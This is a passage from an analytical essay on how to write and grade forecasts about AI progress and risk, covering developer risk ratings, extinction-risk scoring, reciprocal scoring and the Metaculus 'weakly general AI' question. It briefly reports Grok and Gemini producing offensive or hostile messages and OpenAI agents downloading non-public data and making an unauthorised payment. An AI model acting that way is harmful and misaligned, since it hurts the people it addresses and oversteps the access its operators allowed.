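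Grading the posts one at a time would remove some of the difficulty. Graders could check whether each message Grok answered invited the offensive content. The forecast was that no such incident would happen, so it failed if even one extreme post was a reply to an innocent message, however much users provoked the rest.

Graders would still have to decide what "so extreme" means. Gemini's message threatened nobody but was aimed at one person, while Grok's posts were public and praised a mass murderer. One way to compare them is to show graders pairs of incidents, without mentioning the forecast, and ask which is worse. A strict grader could also exclude an incident from July because the forecast appears in the scenario's chapter on late 2025, though the AI Futures Project did not do so.

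### When the developer controls the evidence

*AI 2027* also forecast that the leading model of late 2025 could give terrorists "substantial help" in designing biological weapons. Nobody can safely test this directly. The AI Futures Project judged the forecast on track because OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capabilities to "High" and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, the third of the AI Safety Levels it uses to set a model's safeguards.

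Those ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because both companies described them as precautions. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI likewise said it lacked definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A forecast that a company will announce a certain rating may therefore come true while a forecast that its model has the corresponding capability remains undecided.

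The company also chooses the tests, interprets the results, decides when to publish them, and can redefine its levels. If its employees made the forecast, they can influence how it is graded. It is hard to guess which way any bias would run, because a high rating makes the model look powerful but also commits the company to expensive safeguards.

A forecast that uses a developer's risk level should cite an archived version of the company's framework and state whether it is about the company's announcement or the model's underlying ability. To grade a forecast about ability, graders need an outside assessor with access to the evidence, as METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's models.

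Forecasts about accidents at AI companies have the same weakness. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată* (Preda, 2026) describes four incidents that OpenAI disclosed about its own agents. In one, an agent downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. A company that publishes such reports looks less safe than one that doesn't, even if both have the same number of accidents.

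Sometimes the company itself does not know about an attack. Segal pointed out that an employee who opens a malicious file during a job interview has a reason not to report it, because that means admitting to looking for another job. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance.

Missing reports matter most for forecasts that something will not happen. If two serious incidents occur and each has a 50% chance of becoming public, there is a 25% chance that neither does. Graders would then wrongly mark a forecast of "no serious incidents" as true. The forecaster can avoid this by predicting that no serious incident will be publicly reported. If the forecast is about the incidents themselves and none has been reported, graders should answer "cannot decide" unless an outside auditor has checked the company's records.

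### Outcomes that nobody could grade

The Brier score does not reward honest forecasts of human extinction. Anyone able to score a forecast of extinction by 2100 will record that it did not happen, so a forecast of probability p will score p². Because lower Brier scores are better, forecasters get the best score by answering 0%, whatever they believe.

The largest attempt to forecast such risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier short-range tournaments, and experts on dangers such as AI and pandemics. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either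 group's forecasts, although the organisers rewarded good arguments.

Graders can score near-term indicators instead of the final outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend groups of short-range questions whose answers should correlate strongly with the long-range outcome but weakly with one another. Graders can settle each question within a few years, but they cannot settle whether the indicators predict the outcome, because that link is itself a forecast.

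Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the date it did. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

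These results count against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but they are much weaker evidence about AI risk. Rapid progress need not lead to disaster, and the four results probably share a cause. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent results.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, so the results do not show whose estimates to trust. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts that a rare harm won't occur will usually score well as long as the harm doesn't occur.

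The next group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Graders should easily agree on what Bostrom has said, but the result will depend on one person's idea of general intelligence.

Conditional forecasts make the link between an indicator and the outcome explicit. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a particular warning sign will appear by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then

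0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%.

In 2030, graders can score the 20% and check whether the forecaster moves to 30% or 5% as promised, but they can't tell whether either of those two figures is right. The gap between the two also doesn't show that preventing the sign would reduce the risk, since something else could cause both the sign and the harm.

Good warning signs are also hard to find. In a later exercise, people worried about AI put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two sides searched together for questions closing by 2030 that would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

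Reciprocal scoring grades forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. A forecaster who predicts r when the other team's median is m can receive the score (r − m)² within days. If the other team's members are equally well informed and report their honest estimates, a forecaster's own best estimate is also a good prediction of their median. Karger and colleagues note that the rules must discourage collusion and lazy guessing, because two teams that both answered 50% to every question would score perfectly.

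*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that randomly assigned people to ordinary accuracy scoring, reciprocal scoring or no scoring. People under reciprocal scoring gave more accurate answers than those who were not scored. Their answers were slightly less accurate than those under ordinary scoring, but this difference was not statistically significant. The result is encouraging, but the experiment had to use questions with known answers. A second study used reciprocal scoring on a question with no observable outcome, which showed how to run the method but could not test whether the answers were right.

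Reciprocal scoring also penalises people who are right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose that in 2022 someone thought AI's Olympiad result had a 50% chance of happening and was asked to predict the superforecasters' median, which was 2.3%. Reporting 50% would have given them a reciprocal score of 0.23, while reporting 2.3% would have scored a perfect 0. Because the result did happen, the 50% forecast has the better Brier score, at 0.25 compared with 0.95 for the 2.3% forecast.

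Karger and colleagues propose "shadowing", which means pairing every ordinary question with a reciprocal one that asks people to predict other forecasters' answers. As outcomes arrive, researchers can check whether the people who predict other forecasters well also predict events well. Researchers will never be able to make that comparison for extinction, so anyone who uses reciprocal scores there has to assume that skill on ordinary questions carries over to questions about extinction.

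## Does precise wording lose what the forecast was about?

Graders agree most easily about things they can count, so organisers who want agreement tend to choose questions about benchmark scores, announcements and revenue. As a result, someone who asked when AI will transform scientific research may instead get an exact answer about how AI performs on a programming test.

The substitution can also bias the results. *Hurtling through 2026* scores ten forecasts, some much easier to grade than others. By August 2026, several AI systems had earned a perfect 42 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which settled one forecast. Another was that an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Of the two AI models that helped with the scoring, one rated this as probably done but undocumented, and the other as probably not done. A tournament that accepted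 only gradeable questions would have kept the olympiad forecast and dropped the party one. *Hurtling through 2026* points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. One likely reason is that companies can train a model by trial and error on any task whose result a computer can check. A list of strict questions may therefore overstate how fast AI is improving at everything else.

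The intelligence writers who defended phrases like "backing down" to Lehner and colleagues also complained that no single event can represent all the concessions such a phrase covers. A strict version of the forecast about Iran might say that Tehran would suspend uranium enrichment by a certain date. But Iran could suspend enrichment as a bargaining move without conceding anything, or keep enriching and give way on inspections.

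A strict criterion does leave something out, but a vague phrase conveys that extra meaning only to readers who understand it the same way. One way to check is to give two writers of the same document ten invented outcomes and ask which ones count as "backing down". If they sort the outcomes alike, written rules can probably capture most of what they mean, and if they don't, they never agreed on what the phrase meant.

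In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It compares Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's, and finds that none is generally accepted.

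### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* is a much-cited attempt to make the idea gradeable. A user called Anthony wrote the question, which opened in January 2020. A single system has to meet four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

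According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. A stricter grader could reach a different verdict on two of the others:

| Criterion | Mollick's count | A stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass the kind of Turing test required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Met | Cannot decide, because nobody has held the contest in that form since 2018 |
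| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns are clear only to someone who understands the situation | Met | Probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Met | Cannot decide, because companies rarely publish all their training data |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Not met | Not met |

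The limit on SAT exams was meant to stop a model from passing by memorising the answers, which is a sensible aim. But it would also prevent a strict grader from confirming an ability that hardly anyone doubts, now that models solve olympiad problems.

The game was meant to test whether a system could learn something new from limited experience. By 2026 there was other evidence of this ability. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI agents in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Anthropic's Claude Fable also finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play. Neither result counts towards the question, which may stay open partly because few developers have a reason to spend time on a 1984 Atari game.

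However, the game was sometimes a meaningful part of the test. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an early OpenAI agent that could use a computer, called the question "resolved in spirit" but found that the agent struggled with spatial relationships.

In July 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. Forecasters put a 50% chance on a date between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The median has moved a long way in both directions:

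| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| 2023 | January 2026 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 |

Between 2023 and June 2026, the expected date moved more than two years later, even though AI improved greatly in that time. Forecasters may have been too optimistic in 2023, but the later forecasts probably also reflect doubts about whether anyone will run the remaining tests and how strictly graders will read the criteria.

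People cite the question as a forecast of something much broader than its four short tests. The first two medians in the table come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, whose headline describes a system that passes those tests as "human-like AI". A system could pass all four and still be unable to manage a month-long project, while another could do most office work but fail because its developer had trained it never to pose as a human. The question is now a poor guide to when either kind of system will arrive.

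Some forecasters may also be answering the headline rather than the criteria. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market on the same idea, was to be settled by whether industry experts agreed it had happened. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system requirement, both part of the original question's criteria. Another refused to bet because industry experts "are biased". The two traders had different events in mind, so the market's 29% is hard to interpret.

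### When a named test falls out of use

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that the organisers held without judges in 2019 and then discontinued. A grader now has to reconstruct what would have won the silver medal, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* tries to do this from archived web pages. The 2018 final had four judges, four programs, four people and four rounds. In each round, every judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The pages do not make clear how much the judges knew about the people they questioned. A judge who knew the person could have identified the program much more easily.

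Even a perfect imitation would sometimes have lost. If judges could only guess, the program would have a one-half chance of fooling each of them and an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four. "Reliably" in the criterion therefore can't mean winning every time, but the criterion doesn't define the word.

The contest also rewarded programs for hiding what they could do. Steve Worswick, who created the 2018 winner, pointed out that a program giving Norway's exact population sounds less human than one answering "no idea". This mattered little when chatbots knew little, but it now makes the test a worse measure of general ability.

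In a later experiment, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute chats. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* called this a useful result but thought that a high-quality test would need expert judges and interviews lasting hours. The criterion also links to a separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, but by December 2024 that question had closed and had not yet been resolved.

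### The 2025 forecasting survey

A survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, shows what simpler questions can do. It asked people to forecast AI's progress during 2025, mostly with numbers, and 421 took part. They expected rapid change. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

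| What people forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
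| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

Revenue was the largest surprise. Forecasters could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, in line with the faster growth rates many respondents used, would have given only $19.2 billion.

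Four other questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

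Some of the scores are also less comparable than they look. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July, so the final score comes from a substantially different test. Epoch AI first gave that score as 66.3% and later corrected it. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks. FrontierMath's starting score came from OpenAI's testing and its final score from Epoch AI's, which often produces lower scores. Cybench forecasters had to predict what companies would report as well as what models could do, and many guessed too low because they expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

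The survey showed fairly clearly that its participants had not, on the whole, exaggerated the speed of progress on benchmarks. It provided much less evidence about when machines will outperform human workers. People who expected this by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference in accuracy as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

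Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree mainly about how closely benchmark progress tracks progress towards replacing human workers, so both could accept every score in the table and keep their views. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely require people to work on several things at once, unlike real AI research. The revenue figure is a better measure of usefulness, and it was nearly double what this unusually optimistic group had expected. But revenue can grow because many customers each save a little time, even if AI is far from replacing them.

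### Keeping the broad question in view

One reply to the objection is to ask several narrow questions about the same broad idea. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus describes a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten very different tasks by the end of 2027. Requiring eight of ten is more forgiving than requiring every criterion. Suppose a truly general system had a 90% chance of a "true" verdict on each criterion, and missed the others only because of outdated tests or missing evidence. If the verdicts were independent, it would meet all four of Metaculus's criteria 66% of the time, but at least eight of ten criteria 93% of the time.

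Using a set of questions does little to reduce agreement, since people can grade each one separately, but grading takes more of their time. The set can lose more of the forecast's meaning if every question misses the same thing. Ten benchmarks with automatic scoring won't show whether AI can organise a wedding, and adding ten more would not help. Forecasts are at least becoming easier to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, though both have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

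Organisers can also pair a strict criterion with a panel's judgment of the broad claim. Graders might record whether a system passed the four tests, while the panel decides whether it should be called weakly general. If the two results differ, readers can see what the strict wording missed. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* does something similar for a harder version of the Metaculus question. Once that question resolves, the market's creator will decide whether the system that met its criteria seems to be AGI. In one snapshot, traders gave a 76% chance that the system would not seem to be AGI.

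That market depends on one person's opinion. A panel would be better, but its members will disagree more than people who read a score off a leaderboard, and their idea of general intelligence may change before the deadline. Organisers can limit that drift by having the panel judge the same hypothetical systems at the start and again at the end. The panel's verdict should have its own probability and score, because a forecaster can be right about the tests and wrong about what they show.

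Another approach is to ask forecasters in advance how far each answer would move them. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will automate most AI research by 2030. They think a certain benchmark result is 95% likely if that is going to happen and 75% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result should raise their 20% to

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.75) = 24%,

while not seeing it should lower their estimate to about 5%. The benchmark is therefore a useful warning that automation may be further off, but weak evidence that it is close.

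Marcus and Brundage did a simple version of this by agreeing that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. When Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus could point to tasks chosen long before. In *Hurtling through 2026*, the forecaster decided what the results meant only after seeing them. Milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, but the forecaster did not think this should automatically raise the probability of more extreme outcomes, partly because the milestones were easy to specify. That is a good reason, but readers can't tell whether the forecaster would have discounted slow progress in the same way. Asking forecasters in advance how results would change their forecasts doesn't make grading harder, because the question itself stays strict. However, it takes more of each forecaster's time, and, as with the conditional forecasts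 of catastrophe, graders can't tell whether the promised changes are the right size.

Finally, organisers can openly retire criteria that are no longer informative. When an amendment would reverse a clear verdict, it is fairer to open a new question and add a notice to the old one explaining what it no longer measures. Organisers therefore should not delete *Montezuma's Revenge* from the Metaculus question. On Mollick's count, doing so would immediately change the answer to "yes" and penalise forecasters who had correctly expected the game to delay that result.

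The opposite temptation is to replace a definition just as AI is about to meet it. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester instead kept the definition of AGI it had published 13 months earlier, judged that Astra met it, and declared that AGI had arrived. Keeping the definition made the verdict predictable, but the words "barely competent" suggest that the definition required less than many readers expect of AGI.

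Forecasts made under a retired criterion are also not directly comparable with those made under its replacement. Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they often calculate both versions of the index for an overlapping period. Forecasting platforms could likewise keep both versions of a question open for a year to show how much of any change in the forecast came from the new wording.
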